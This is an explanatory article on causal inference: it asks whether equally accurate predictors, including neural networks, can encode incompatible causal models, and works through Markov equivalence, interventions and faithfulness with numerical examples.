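# Can two equally accurate predictors carry incompatible causal world models?

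## What it means for a predictor to carry a causal world model

A predictor is any system that outputs probabilities or guesses about some variables when given others, such as a weather model, an image classifier or a large language model. A causal model instead describes which variables influence which, and how, so it implies what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. Two equally accurate predictors of the same thing would have to agree about its causes if good prediction required a correct causal model, even a hidden one.

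Two predictors can match passive data perfectly and still carry different causal models, because such data, however plentiful, usually fits several causal models equally well. There are exceptions, depending on what a predictor must do to count as accurate. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an important one for agents whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large range of changes to their environment. For almost every decision task of the kind studied, such an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of the environment, and the model becomes exact if the choices are optimal. The causal models of two such agents can therefore differ only slightly about the causes that affect their goal.

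### A barometer and a storm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) borrows a standard example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. The falling mercury is an excellent sign of the storm but does not cause it. A causal graph represents causes with arrows, here one from air pressure to the barometer and one from air pressure to the storm. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. A full causal model consists of the graph and the probability of each variable's values given its parents.

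Suppose (the figures are invented) that pressure drops on 20% of days. On those days the barometer falls with probability 95% and a storm follows with probability 80%. On all other days the two probabilities are 5% and 10%. The probability of any combination is then a product of three terms:

P(pressure, barometer, storm) = P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

From this it follows that a storm comes on 24% of all days, but on about 68% of the days when the mercury falls.

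Now suppose someone forces the mercury down by hand. This is an intervention, written do(X = x): it sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes the effect on the graph as "breaking" the arrows that point into the variable. The barometer's term drops out of the product, the other two stay as they were, and the probability of a storm is back at 24%. The general rule is the truncated factorisation formula, which Richens and Everitt use to define what makes a network of probabilities causal:

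P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over all variables not in X, if v is consistent with x, and 0 otherwise

Here v is an assignment of values to all the variables, x is the set of values forced on the variables X, and paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. If v agrees with x, its probability under the intervention is the product of the usual probabilities of the variables outside X, each given its parents. If v contradicts x, its probability is zero.

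In a rival model, the arrows run from the barometer to air pressure and from air pressure to the storm. This is physically absurd, but because P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) equals P(barometer) × P(pressure | barometer), the rival can assign exactly the same probability as the correct model to every combination of the three variables. No record of how often the combinations occur could therefore distinguish the two models. Graphs like these, which imply the same conditional independences, are called Markov equivalent. In the rival model, however, forcing the mercury down also lowers the pressure, so the probability of a storm after the intervention is 68%, compared with 24% in the correct model.

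### Breiman's Rashomon effect

Statisticians knew of a milder form of this problem long before large neural networks. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. Suppose a linear regression may use any five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Each gave a different picture of the data.

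Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, report that the Rashomon effect, in which many different models are equally good, occurs in many real datasets. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that the models' fit therefore cannot reveal which of them generated the data.

This does not amount to a causal disagreement. A regression coefficient measures how much a variable contributes to the prediction alongside the others in the equation, and two variables that carry nearly the same information can replace each other without implying different causes. Breiman also compares only total error, so two of his equations could have the same error overall and still make different predictions in many individual cases.

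### Four grades of agreement

"Equally accurate" is ambiguous. It can mean that two predictors have the same score or that they give the same outputs. The outputs may match on the training distribution (the kind of cases the training data contains), on every possible input, including inputs that never occur in practice, or under interventions. A benchmark result shows only that the scores are equal, and predictors with equal scores can still disagree often. For example, two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can make their mistakes on different cases, and so disagree on 20% of all cases.

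Two predictors can agree across the whole training distribution, which is a much stronger condition, and still follow different rules. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built images that each contain three handwritten digits in coloured ink. One digit is a pointer that selects the digit on the left if it is below five and the digit on the right otherwise. The label depends on whether the selected digit is five or more. In the training images, large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on hue give identical labels to every training image.

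After training on up to 60,000 of these images, convolutional networks (a standard design for image recognition) made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited single digits, which broke the link between hue and size. The networks departed from the shape rule on 26% of the edits, as often as the hue rule does, because they had learned to go by colour. More images of the same kind could not have corrected this, but when one training digit in ten had a random hue, the error fell with more data to 3%.

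Two networks that gave the same output for every possible image would also agree on edited images, since an edited image is still an image. They could still carry different causal models, as the barometer example shows. Every combination of pressure, mercury and storm occurs on some days, so the correct model and its rival agree on every possible input. Given only a low reading, both put the chance of a storm at 68%. They differ only when someone has forced the mercury down. The reading itself is the same in that case, so a larger test set of readings cannot expose the difference. Either the predictor's input has to include the fact that someone forced the value, or an investigator has to infer its causal model in some other way, for example from how it acts.

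The causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), shows that for almost all causal models, as in the barometer example, the answers to passive questions do not settle all the questions about interventions. Likewise, according to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), several neural networks can be equally consistent with one passive distribution and still generate different distributions under intervention.

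*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much of a causal model passive data can leave undetermined. In one family of models, n yes-or-no variables form a tree. A fair coin sets the variable at the root, and every other variable copies its parent. Every such tree produces the same passive data, with all the variables at 0 half the time and all at 1 the other half. There are nⁿ⁻¹ of these trees, so with ten variables, a billion causal models produce the same distribution. Intervening on each variable in turn reveals the whole tree, because setting a variable to 0 also sets its descendants to 0 and leaves each of the others equally likely to be 0 or 1.

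Emadi designed this family to make the gap large, and variables that always match exactly are rare outside such constructions. When each variable has its own independent noise and every combination of values is possible, knowing the graph nearly eliminates the gap. Under those conditions, the direction and placement of the arrows are mainly what the passive data do not determine.

### What a network represents and how it computes

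The "causal structure" of a neural network can mean two things. It can mean what the network represents about causes in the world, for instance that falling air pressure, not the falling mercury in a barometer, brings a storm. It can also mean the mechanism by which the network turns inputs into outputs. This mechanism is causal too, since a researcher can overwrite the value of an internal unit and watch the output change, but its causes and effects may not correspond to those in the weather.

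The literature uses "causal world model" both for a representation that affects a network's output and for a model of cause and effect in the world, so the two are easy to confuse. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network contains a world model if some simple function can read a simplified state of the world off its internal activity. In practice the function is often a linear probe, a simple model trained to do this. They call the world model causal if the representation affects the network's output. One of their examples is a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. When the researchers fixed the neuron at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the text was positive. This is good evidence that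 the neuron affects the output, but it is no evidence that the network models what makes customers unhappy. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the modelling of actions and their effects to later work.

Richens and Everitt, by contrast, say that an agent has learned a causal model when its policy, the rule that takes it from observations to decisions, contains enough information to reconstruct one. They make no claim about what goes on inside the agent. The same system can meet their definition and fail that of Li and colleagues, who point out that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly but deny that it would have a model of the game. A lookup table of near-optimal decisions for every change of conditions would satisfy Richens and Everitt's definition. The term "causal world model" is most useful when it covers both the model a system encodes and the model it acts as if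 it had, with "internal mechanism" kept as a separate term.

A further experiment by Khanzadeh and colleagues shows how evidence can support correct conclusions about a network's behaviour but wrong ones about its mechanism. Their procedure starts from a set of candidate models of a network. It repeatedly picks an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, discards those that the result contradicts, and stops when no intervention within a cost limit can separate the survivors. The researchers tried it on three networks for which every candidate wrongly represented a certain internal unit as controlling the choice between the left and right digit. A separate part of the network actually controlled that choice. When the procedure could edit only the image, its conclusions about these networks' behaviour were correct. Once it could also set the internal unit, 97% of runs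 at one cost limit ended in a false guarantee, because the candidates did not differ about that unit and the procedure therefore did not look for interventions to test it. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

Most of the cases below concern what a system represents about the world: the pairs of causal graphs, the effects that cancel out, the medical AI, the agents in changed conditions, the transformer that predicts orbits, and the two agents with different hidden variables. The networks that add in different ways and the small network with many explanations concern internal mechanism. The comparison of concepts across large models concerns both, because it uses internal activity as evidence for conclusions about the world.

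### When two models are incompatible

Two models can differ without disagreeing. For example, one might give air pressure in millibars and the other in inches of mercury. The concept of identifiability separates real differences from differences of notation. Something is identifiable if the available evidence and stated assumptions together determine it uniquely.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, distinguish two versions of identifiability. Strong identifiability requires any two candidate models W₁ and W₂ that imply the same observable distribution to be the same model, W₁ = W₂. This requirement is usually too strict. In their example, a robot is at a table with a red block and a blue block. One model may store the red block in its first slot and the blue in its second, while another does the reverse, and the two can still lead to identical predictions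 and decisions. Identifiability up to equivalence therefore requires only W₁ ~ W₂, which means that the models differ at most by a harmless relabelling.

The relabelling has to extend to the actions. If the slots are swapped but the command "push the block in slot one" stays the same, the robot pushes the wrong block. Two causal models are incompatible if, under every relabelling that matches up their variables and interventions, they predict different effects for at least one intervention. Models built on different variables need a translation before anyone can apply this test. Kori and Russo note that Markov equivalence, a recognised equivalence between graphs, need not preserve the effects of actions. For example, the two barometer models are Markov equivalent but incompatible.

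Whether evidence can settle such a disagreement depends on the assumptions that accompany it. If we know that pressure changes before the mercury does, and that causes never come after their effects, we can rule out the rival model without an experiment. Without that knowledge, we could settle the matter by holding the mercury down for a number of days. The answer also depends on which interventions are possible. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) defines a restricted kind of equivalence, in which two models need only agree on a given set of interventions. If nobody can reach the barometer or alter the pressure, the two weather models are equivalent in this sense but still incompatible.

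## Two causal graphs that fit the same data, and the experiments that separate them

Two incompatible causal models can fit the same data even when there are only two variables. Let X be 1 if a person exercises and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the person sleeps well and 0 if not. Suppose P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. Then 40% of people exercise and sleep well, 40% do neither, 10% only exercise, and 10% only sleep well.

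In one model, exercise affects sleep (X→Y); in the other, sleeping well makes people more inclined to exercise (Y→X). The second model has P(Y=1) = 0.5, and Bayes' rule gives P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Each combination of X and Y has the same probability under both models, so more records of the same kind will never distinguish them.

Suppose someone makes people exercise, which is the intervention do(X=1). Under X→Y, the term P(Y | X) still applies, so P(Y=1) is 0.8. Under Y→X, the intervention removes the term P(X | Y) and does not affect sleep, so P(Y=1) stays at 0.5. Among 100 people made to exercise, the first model predicts about 80 good sleepers and the second about 50, a difference large enough that random variation would almost never hide it.

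The experiment works best alongside the passive records, as *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) explains with a similar pair of variables. If an experimenter without passive records makes some people exercise and stops others, and half of each group sleep well, the result rules out an effect of exercise on sleep (X→Y). It cannot show whether sleep affects exercise or the two are unrelated, because forcing X removes any influence that Y had on it.

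### Which arrows passive data can orient

With three variables, passive data sometimes reveals the direction of an arrow. The general criterion, which Verma and Pearl proved in 1990, is that two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same v-structures. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction. In a v-structure, two non-adjacent variables both have arrows into a third.

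Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, illustrate the criterion with four graphs:

- X→Z→Y, a chain
- X←Z→Y, a fork
- X←Z←Y, the chain reversed
- X→Z←Y, a collider

All four have the same adjacencies, since Z is joined to both X and Y, which are not joined to each other. The chains and the fork have no v-structure, so these three are Markov equivalent. In each of them X and Y are generally correlated but become independent once Z is known. Bayes' rule turns any of their factorisations into the others:

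P(x) P(z | x) P(y | z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z) = P(y) P(z | y) P(x | z)

The two barometer models are an instance of this, the correct one being a fork and its rival a chain.

The collider has a v-structure at Z and produces the opposite pattern. Suppose two people independently set two switches, and a light comes on when at least one switch is on. The position of one switch then gives no information about the other. But if the light is on and the first switch is off, the second must be on. Passive data are therefore enough to distinguish a collider from the other three graphs, provided that the independences in the data come from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel.

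### What an experiment on one variable settles

Suppose that in the chain, the fork and the reversed chain, every variable is 1 half the time and adjacent variables agree with probability 0.8, as exercise and sleep do. All three graphs then produce the same passive data. The table gives the probabilities after an intervention on Z or on X.

| Graph | do(Z=1): P(X=1) | do(Z=1): P(Y=1) | do(X=1): P(Z=1) | do(X=1): P(Y=1) |
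|---|---|---|---|---|
| X→Z→Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| X←Z→Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X←Z←Y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Forcing Z separates all three graphs, because only the variables downstream of Z respond, and those differ in each graph. Forcing X separates only the first graph from the other two. In both the fork and the reversed chain, X has no effects, so forcing it changes no other variable and can't show whether Z drives Y or Y drives Z.

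Hauser and Bühlmann turned this reasoning into a general test for two Markov equivalent graphs and a list of experiments, each of which forces certain variables. For each experiment, the test deletes every arrow pointing into a forced variable in both graphs, then checks whether the same pairs of variables are still linked. If they are for every experiment, the graphs belong to the same interventional equivalence class, and no data from those experiments can separate them. For example, an intervention on X cannot separate the fork from the reversed chain, because it leaves only the link between Z and Y in both. The test requires that each variable be left alone in at least one experiment. Including passive data always satisfies this condition.

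Many real interventions leave a variable dependent on its causes. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from genetics. A gene knockout silences a gene completely and so removes its dependence on the genes that regulate it, while a knockdown reduces the gene's activity but leaves the regulation in place. Interventions that remove the dependence, such as knockouts, are called perfect, and those that don't are called imperfect or soft.

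Soft interventions are as informative as hard ones when passive data is also available. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018) prove this in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* by adding a node for each experiment, with arrows into the variables it targets, and applying Verma and Pearl's criterion to the enlarged graph. Suppose a campaign (E) encourages exercise (X). If sleep (Y) affects exercise, the graph is E→X←Y, which has a v-structure. If exercise affects sleep, the graph is E→X→Y, which has none. If the campaign raises the share of people who exercise from 50% to 70%, the share who sleep well rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% under X→Y and stays at 50% under Y→X.

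Without passive data, perfect interventions on X and on Y, in separate experiments, are enough to orient the arrow between them, but Yang and colleagues show that two soft interventions are not. Under either arrow, each experiment alters a different one of the two terms in the factorisation. No term stays unaltered in both experiments, so there is nothing to compare, and either arrow can reproduce both sets of results exactly.

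Each further experiment either shrinks the class or leaves it unchanged. Brouillard and colleagues note that with passive data and a separate intervention on every variable, the class contains only the true graph. Identifying that graph from data still requires some regularity assumptions, including that the variables have no hidden common cause and that interventions visibly affect the variables downstream of them.

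### How large equivalence classes are

If equivalence classes usually contained only one or two graphs, passive data would nearly settle the causal graph, and accurate predictors would have little room to disagree about it. Early counts suggested that classes are small. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2001) found that, for small graphs, classes contain fewer than four graphs on average and the vast majority contain 24 or fewer. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (Schmid and Sly, 2022) proved that a randomly chosen graph's class has an expected size below a fixed bound, however many variables there are. Simulations put the ratio of graphs to classes at about 3.94 and suggest that roughly one graph in fourteen is alone in its class.

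These averages treat every graph as equally likely. Most graphs on many variables are dense, with arrows between a large share of the pairs, and a dense random graph tends to contain many v-structures, which fix the directions of arrows. (But a graph in which every pair is adjacent has no v-structures, and its equivalence class contains n! graphs, or 3,628,800 for ten variables.) Researchers usually expect real causal systems to be sparse, with each variable directly connected to only a few others.

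Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, study sparse graphs, in which the average number of neighbours per variable stays fixed as the graph grows. They prove that the expected class size for these graphs grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. Their proof uses Chickering's 1995 rule that reversing a single arrow keeps a graph in its class exactly when the variables at the arrow's two ends have the same parents apart from each other. In the chain X→Z→Y, the first arrow meets this condition, and reversing it gives the fork. The second arrow fails it because X is a parent of Z but not of Y, and reversing that arrow alone would produce the collider.

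Sparse random graphs contain many variables whose only parent has no parents. The arrow from such a parent to its child is always reversible. If k of these arrows share no endpoints, each can point either way independently of the rest, which gives at least 2ᵏ equivalent graphs, or more than a million when k is 20.

Allowing feedback loops or hidden common causes has a similar effect, even if all graphs are equally likely. With feedback loops allowed, the expected class size for n variables is at least 2 to the power n/12, because separate loops can each run in either direction. With hidden common causes allowed, the exponent grows with the square of n, and passive data often cannot even show whether an arrow exists.

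The sparse result applies to very large graphs. Its proof guarantees so few reversible arrows that the bound is trivial for a graph of a few dozen variables, and Jahn and colleagues ask for numerical studies of smaller graphs. Class size is also a poor measure of how many experiments a problem needs. If the twenty pairs are unconnected to one another, a single experiment that randomises one member of every pair, combined with the passive data, would orient all twenty arrows.

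### Mediation models in psychology

Psychologists face this problem whenever they fit a mediation model, in which a treatment X affects an outcome Y partly through a mediator M. In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) work through an example with correlations of 0.10 between X and M, 0.74 between X and Y, and 0.47 between M and Y. The model they stipulate as true has effects of 0.10 from X to M, 0.40 from M to Y, and 0.70 directly from X to Y. The indirect effect through M is therefore 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04.

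Reversing the arrow between M and Y gives a model in which Y comes between X and M. Its coefficients are 0.74 from X to Y, 0.88 from Y to M and −0.55 from X to M, so the indirect effect is now 0.65. The two models reproduce the same three correlations and have identical fit statistics. But raising M by one standard deviation would raise Y by 0.40 standard deviations in the first model and not at all in the second.

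Journal reviewers sometimes ask for this reversal as a check, assuming that the model with the larger or more significant indirect effect is more plausible. That rule would select the wrong model here. The sizes of the coefficients depend on the arrows the researcher assumed, and they are not evidence of which way the arrows point.

All three variables are directly connected to each other, so the model implies no independences, and six graphs fit equally well. Allowing for hidden common causes raises the number to 109, and the correlations determine the coefficients in only 25 of those. Cintron and Thoemmes use a 2021 study by Shuman and colleagues to show how many of these graphs an experiment can rule out. Participants read a randomly assigned article about a violent or nonviolent protest, then rated how constructively disruptive the protest was and how much they supported concessions to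 the protesters. Randomising the article rules out 104 of the 109 graphs, because nothing about the participants can have influenced which article they received.

The five remaining graphs differ only in how perceived disruption and support for concessions are related. Assuming that perceived disruption comes first leaves three graphs, and assuming that it also has some effect on support leaves two. One is the published model. The other adds a hidden common cause of both answers, such as general sympathy for protesters. Cintron and Thoemmes consider it implausible to rule out such a cause when only the article was randomised.

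### Which actions count as interventions

An experiment that changed only perceived disruption would help, but it is hard to design. For example, a more vivid article might change both how disruptive the protest seems and how much readers like the protesters. In a causal graph, an intervention on a variable changes that variable alone, but the graph doesn't show which real-world actions would achieve this.

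Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that this gap can make a causal model impossible to refute. In a dialogue they invent, Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to test this by setting B to 5, which should leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that fixes B at 5 but also fixes A at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries another action, A keeps its usual distribution, and she declares her model confirmed. No result could have counted against her model, because she accepts an action as the right intervention only if the outcome matches her prediction.

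A believer in Y→X can use the same defence in the exercise example. Suppose people are made to exercise and 80% of them sleep well, when the believer expected 50%. The believer can say that the programme also improved their sleep in some way other than through exercise, and so intervened on both variables. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this interpretation of interventions, every causal model that fits the passive data is consistent with the result of every possible experiment.

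They also prove that the circularity is hard to avoid, because four reasonable-looking rules for matching actions to interventions lead straight to it:

- An action that produces exactly the distribution a model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has in mind.
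- An action that creates dependencies the graph does not allow counts as no intervention at all.

Any interpretation that obeys all four is circular for every action that changes the data, so at least one rule has to go.

One option is to drop the first rule and accept only perfect interventions. An action then refutes the model if no perfect intervention could explain its result. Jørgensen and colleagues use this reading to reject a model of heart disease built on total cholesterol, when its two components, LDL and HDL, are separate variables in the underlying process. But if an action cuts one variable off from its causes and only shifts another, this reading can lead us to reject a model that reproduces every distribution correctly.

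Scientists mostly escape the circle by deciding what counts as an intervention before they see the result. If a lottery determines who joins the exercise programme, that is good evidence that nothing else about the participants did. That the programme affects sleep only through exercise is a further assumption, which needs support from what is known about the programme. What an experiment shows therefore always depends on some background knowledge of this kind, though this dependence is much weaker than Sofia's.

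### Breaking the tie without an experiment

Passive data can sometimes be enough to determine the direction of a causal arrow, given assumptions about the form of the relationship. Suppose X is the roll of one die, a second die is rolled out of sight, and Y is the total. Y equals X plus noise (the second die), and the noise has the same distribution whatever X is. But X can't be written as a function of Y plus noise independent of Y, because a total of 2 means that X was 1, while a total of 7 leaves all six values equally likely. Anyone who knows that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise can therefore infer that the arrow runs from X to Y.

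If the relationship is linear, the test can identify the causal direction only when the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped). With Gaussian variables, X varies by the same amount around its predicted value for every value of Y, so both directions pass. This is why the correlations in the mediation example could not determine the direction of any arrow. Cintron and Thoemmes point out that non-Gaussian errors could make this possible in a linear model. Nonlinear functions with additive noise can also make the direction identifiable, apart from special cases. Even this approach fails in the two-valued exercise example, because each variable equals the other with a 20% chance of a flip, whichever is the cause.

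A flexible predictor doesn't have to satisfy any of these assumptions. It can represent the dice backwards by drawing a total from 2 to 12 with the right frequencies, then drawing the first die from the values compatible with that total. All 36 combinations of the two dice have the correct probabilities, so the backward model predicts as well as the forward one. A language model that generates text one word at a time can similarly represent effects before causes, because any joint distribution can be written as a sequence of conditional probabilities in any order.

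Brouillard and colleagues search for causal graphs with neural networks, and one version of their method can approximate essentially any probability density. Given enough data and some regularity conditions, the search finds a graph in the correct interventional equivalence class. They note that narrowing the result further requires more assumptions about the distributions, so the method's flexibility limits how precisely it can identify the graph.

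A learner that favours compact models might still choose the forward version of the dice model, because it needs only one distribution for the hidden die, while the backward version needs one for each of the eleven totals. This preference breaks the tie correctly only when the causal direction is also the simpler one to describe.

### When the data includes experiments

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that ordinary probability can answer any causal question, without a special theory of causation, if the model covers both the situation observed and the situation after the intervention. Their main example is a simulated population that takes aspirin for headaches. People with severe headaches take more aspirin, so larger doses are correlated with longer headaches, even though doubling the dose assigned to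 a person would halve the expected length of the headache.

One way to find the effect of an assigned dose is to write a single joint distribution for two worlds. In the first, people choose their own dose. In the second, someone assigns it regardless of severity. The model assumes that severity has the same distribution in both worlds, and that duration depends on dose and severity in the same way. Predictions for the second world can then be calculated from data in the first using the usual rules of probability, and the do( ) notation is shorthand for such two-world models.

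This is correct, but it does not solve the problem of equivalent graphs, because the causal content is now in the assumptions about what the two worlds share. In the exercise example, a modeller who assumes that P(Y | X) carries over to the world of forced exercise gets 0.8, and one who assumes that P(Y) carries over gets 0.5. Passive data is consistent with both assumptions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues themselves warn that Markov equivalent graphs can describe the same distribution equally well but give different answers when used to derive the effects of interventions.

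Their argument is stronger when the data contains records from both worlds, each with a variable E that is 1 if a lottery decided whether the person exercised and 0 if the person chose. P(Y=1 | X=1, E=1) is then an ordinary conditional probability, equal to 0.8 if exercise affects sleep and 0.5 if sleep affects exercise. A predictor must get this probability right to be accurate on these records. Two predictors that give the same probabilities across all the records therefore agree about the effect of forced exercise, whatever graph either one might encode.

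Large language models are trained partly on text about interventions, including reports of clinical trials and laboratory experiments, so their training data are not purely passive. But a record of an action is not enough to establish the action's effect, because people usually act for reasons. The aspirin users' records describe actions, yet they make aspirin appear to prolong headaches. The text has to indicate that the action was chosen at random or describe everything relevant that influenced the choice. The same wording can also cover different interventions. Trials that "lowered cholesterol" may have lowered LDL, HDL or both, and a predictor that learns one average effect for the phrase can be wrong about a new drug that acts on only one of them.

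Even perfect reports directly constrain a predictor's answers only about the experiments that someone ran. Suppose a literature contains any amount of passive data on X, Z and Y, and flawless trials in which forcing X had no effect on Z or Y. The fork X←Z→Y and the reversed chain X←Z←Y both fit all of this evidence. If someone then forces Y to 1 for the first time, a predictor that encodes the fork will give X = 1 a probability of 0.5, while one that encodes the reversed chain will give it 0.68.

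## Causal effects that cancel out: the faithfulness assumption

Two causal graphs can generate exactly the same data without being Markov equivalent. If effects in one graph cancel, the data can contain an independence that the graph's arrows do not imply, and a different graph may then fit equally well.

Consider a house whose boiler responds to the weather. Let X be how cold it is outside, M the heat from the boiler and Y the indoor temperature, each measured as a deviation from its average, in suitable units. Cold weather cools the house directly, but it also makes the boiler give out more heat. This is model A:

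- X = e₀
- M = X + e₁
- Y = M − X + e₂

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting the second equation into the third gives Y = e₁ + e₂. X cancels out, so the indoor temperature is independent of the weather, even though the weather affects it along two paths.

Model B has the graph X→M←Y. X has variance 1, Y has variance 2, and the two are independent. The boiler responds to both, with M = X + 0.5Y + e₃, where e₃ is independent noise of variance 0.5. Neither the weather nor the boiler affects the indoor temperature, which is as absurd as a barometer that controls the air pressure. But the numbers match:

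| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Var(X) | 1 | 1 |
| Var(M) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 2 |
| Var(Y) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Cov(X, M) | 1 | 1 |
| Cov(M, Y) | Var(e₁) = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Cov(X, Y) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

All the means are zero, and the means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two joint distributions are identical. Predictors built on A and on B give the same outputs. For example, both estimate the indoor temperature as M − X from the boiler and the weather, and as M/2 from the boiler alone.

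Now suppose someone sets the boiler by hand, which is do(M=m). In model A, Y becomes m − X + e₂, with an expected value of m. In model B, the expected value stays at 0. Changing the weather would not reveal this difference, because under do(X=x) the expected indoor temperature is x − x = 0 in model A and 0 in model B. No arrow points into X in either model, so setting X to a value has the same results as observing that value, and both models predict the same results.

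### Why causal discovery would choose the wrong model

Many causal discovery methods, which infer a causal graph from data, assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. Model A's graph joins every pair of variables, so it implies no independences. But X and Y are independent in the data, so faithfulness rules out A. Model B's graph implies this independence and no others, and by Verma and Pearl's criterion no other graph is equivalent to it. With enough data, such a method would return B with both arrows oriented.

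A preference for simple graphs leads to the same mistake. Squires and Uhler describe a weaker assumption, that the true graph has fewer arrows than any non-equivalent graph that fits the data but would stop fitting if any arrow were removed. B has two arrows and A has three, so this assumption favors B. The investigator could not detect the mistake from the data, because the data are faithful to B.

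Knowing the order of events would prevent the error. If X comes before M and M before Y, we can regress Y on both earlier variables. This gives coefficients of −1 for the weather and 1 for the boiler, which recovers both of A's arrows into Y. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) point out in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that, for a three-variable model of the same form, faithfulness is a problem only because the order is unknown.

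### The defence from measure zero

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Let a be the effect of X on M, b the effect of M on Y, and c the direct effect of X on Y. Then Cov(X, Y) = c + ab, which is zero only if c = −ab. The values that cancel form a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible values of a, b and c, and a surface has no volume (it has "measure zero"). If the three effects were drawn from any smooth distribution over that space, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero. Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents holds for "almost every" decision task in a similar sense.

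Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) add in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that ordinary statistical practice already relies on faithfulness. Researchers often drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero, which assumes that a variable with no association with the outcome has no effect on it.

Faithfulness can also fail without paths that cancel. Suppose two switches on a staircase control one light, and each is up or down with equal probability, independently of the other. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch affects the light, but the position of either one alone gives no information about whether the light is on. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) discusses such relationships and suggests that they may be uncommon in nature.

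Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that the measure-zero argument does not favour faithfulness over its alternatives. One alternative is to assume that two variables are uncorrelated, after linear adjustment for others, exactly when the graph implies that they are independent given those others. The two assumptions are equivalent in linear Gaussian models, for which the argument was first made, but elsewhere neither implies the other. For example, if the third equation of model A were Y = 2X − M + e₂, then M and Y would be uncorrelated. With Gaussian noise they would also be independent, but with non-Gaussian noise they would be dependent, and the distribution would still be faithful. Kugler and colleagues consider both assumptions untestable and conclude that the preference for faithfulness is a convention.

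### Near-cancellation in finite samples

A near-cancellation can be just as misleading as an exact one, which may have probability zero. Suppose the direct effect of the cold in model A is −0.98 instead of −1. The correlation between X and Y is then about 0.014. In 1,000 records, random variation alone produces correlations of around 0.03, and detecting the true correlation four times out of five would take about 40,000 records. The best predictor with B's graph would be completely wrong about the boiler but would predict almost as well as the true model, giving a typical record a probability density only 0.01% lower.

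The strong faithfulness assumption is meant to exclude such cases. It requires every correlation that the graph does not force to be zero, including correlations with other variables held fixed, to be larger than some threshold λ. For the assumption to be useful with n records, λ has to be roughly 1/√n, or about 0.01 for 10,000 records.

The parameter values that violate strong faithfulness no longer have measure zero, because each surface of exact cancellations has thickened into a slab. Uhler and colleagues measured how much of the space these slabs fill by generating random graphs and drawing every effect uniformly between −1 and 1. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly all the models violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.1, about 90% did at 0.01, and about 70% did at 0.001, a threshold that corresponds to a million records.

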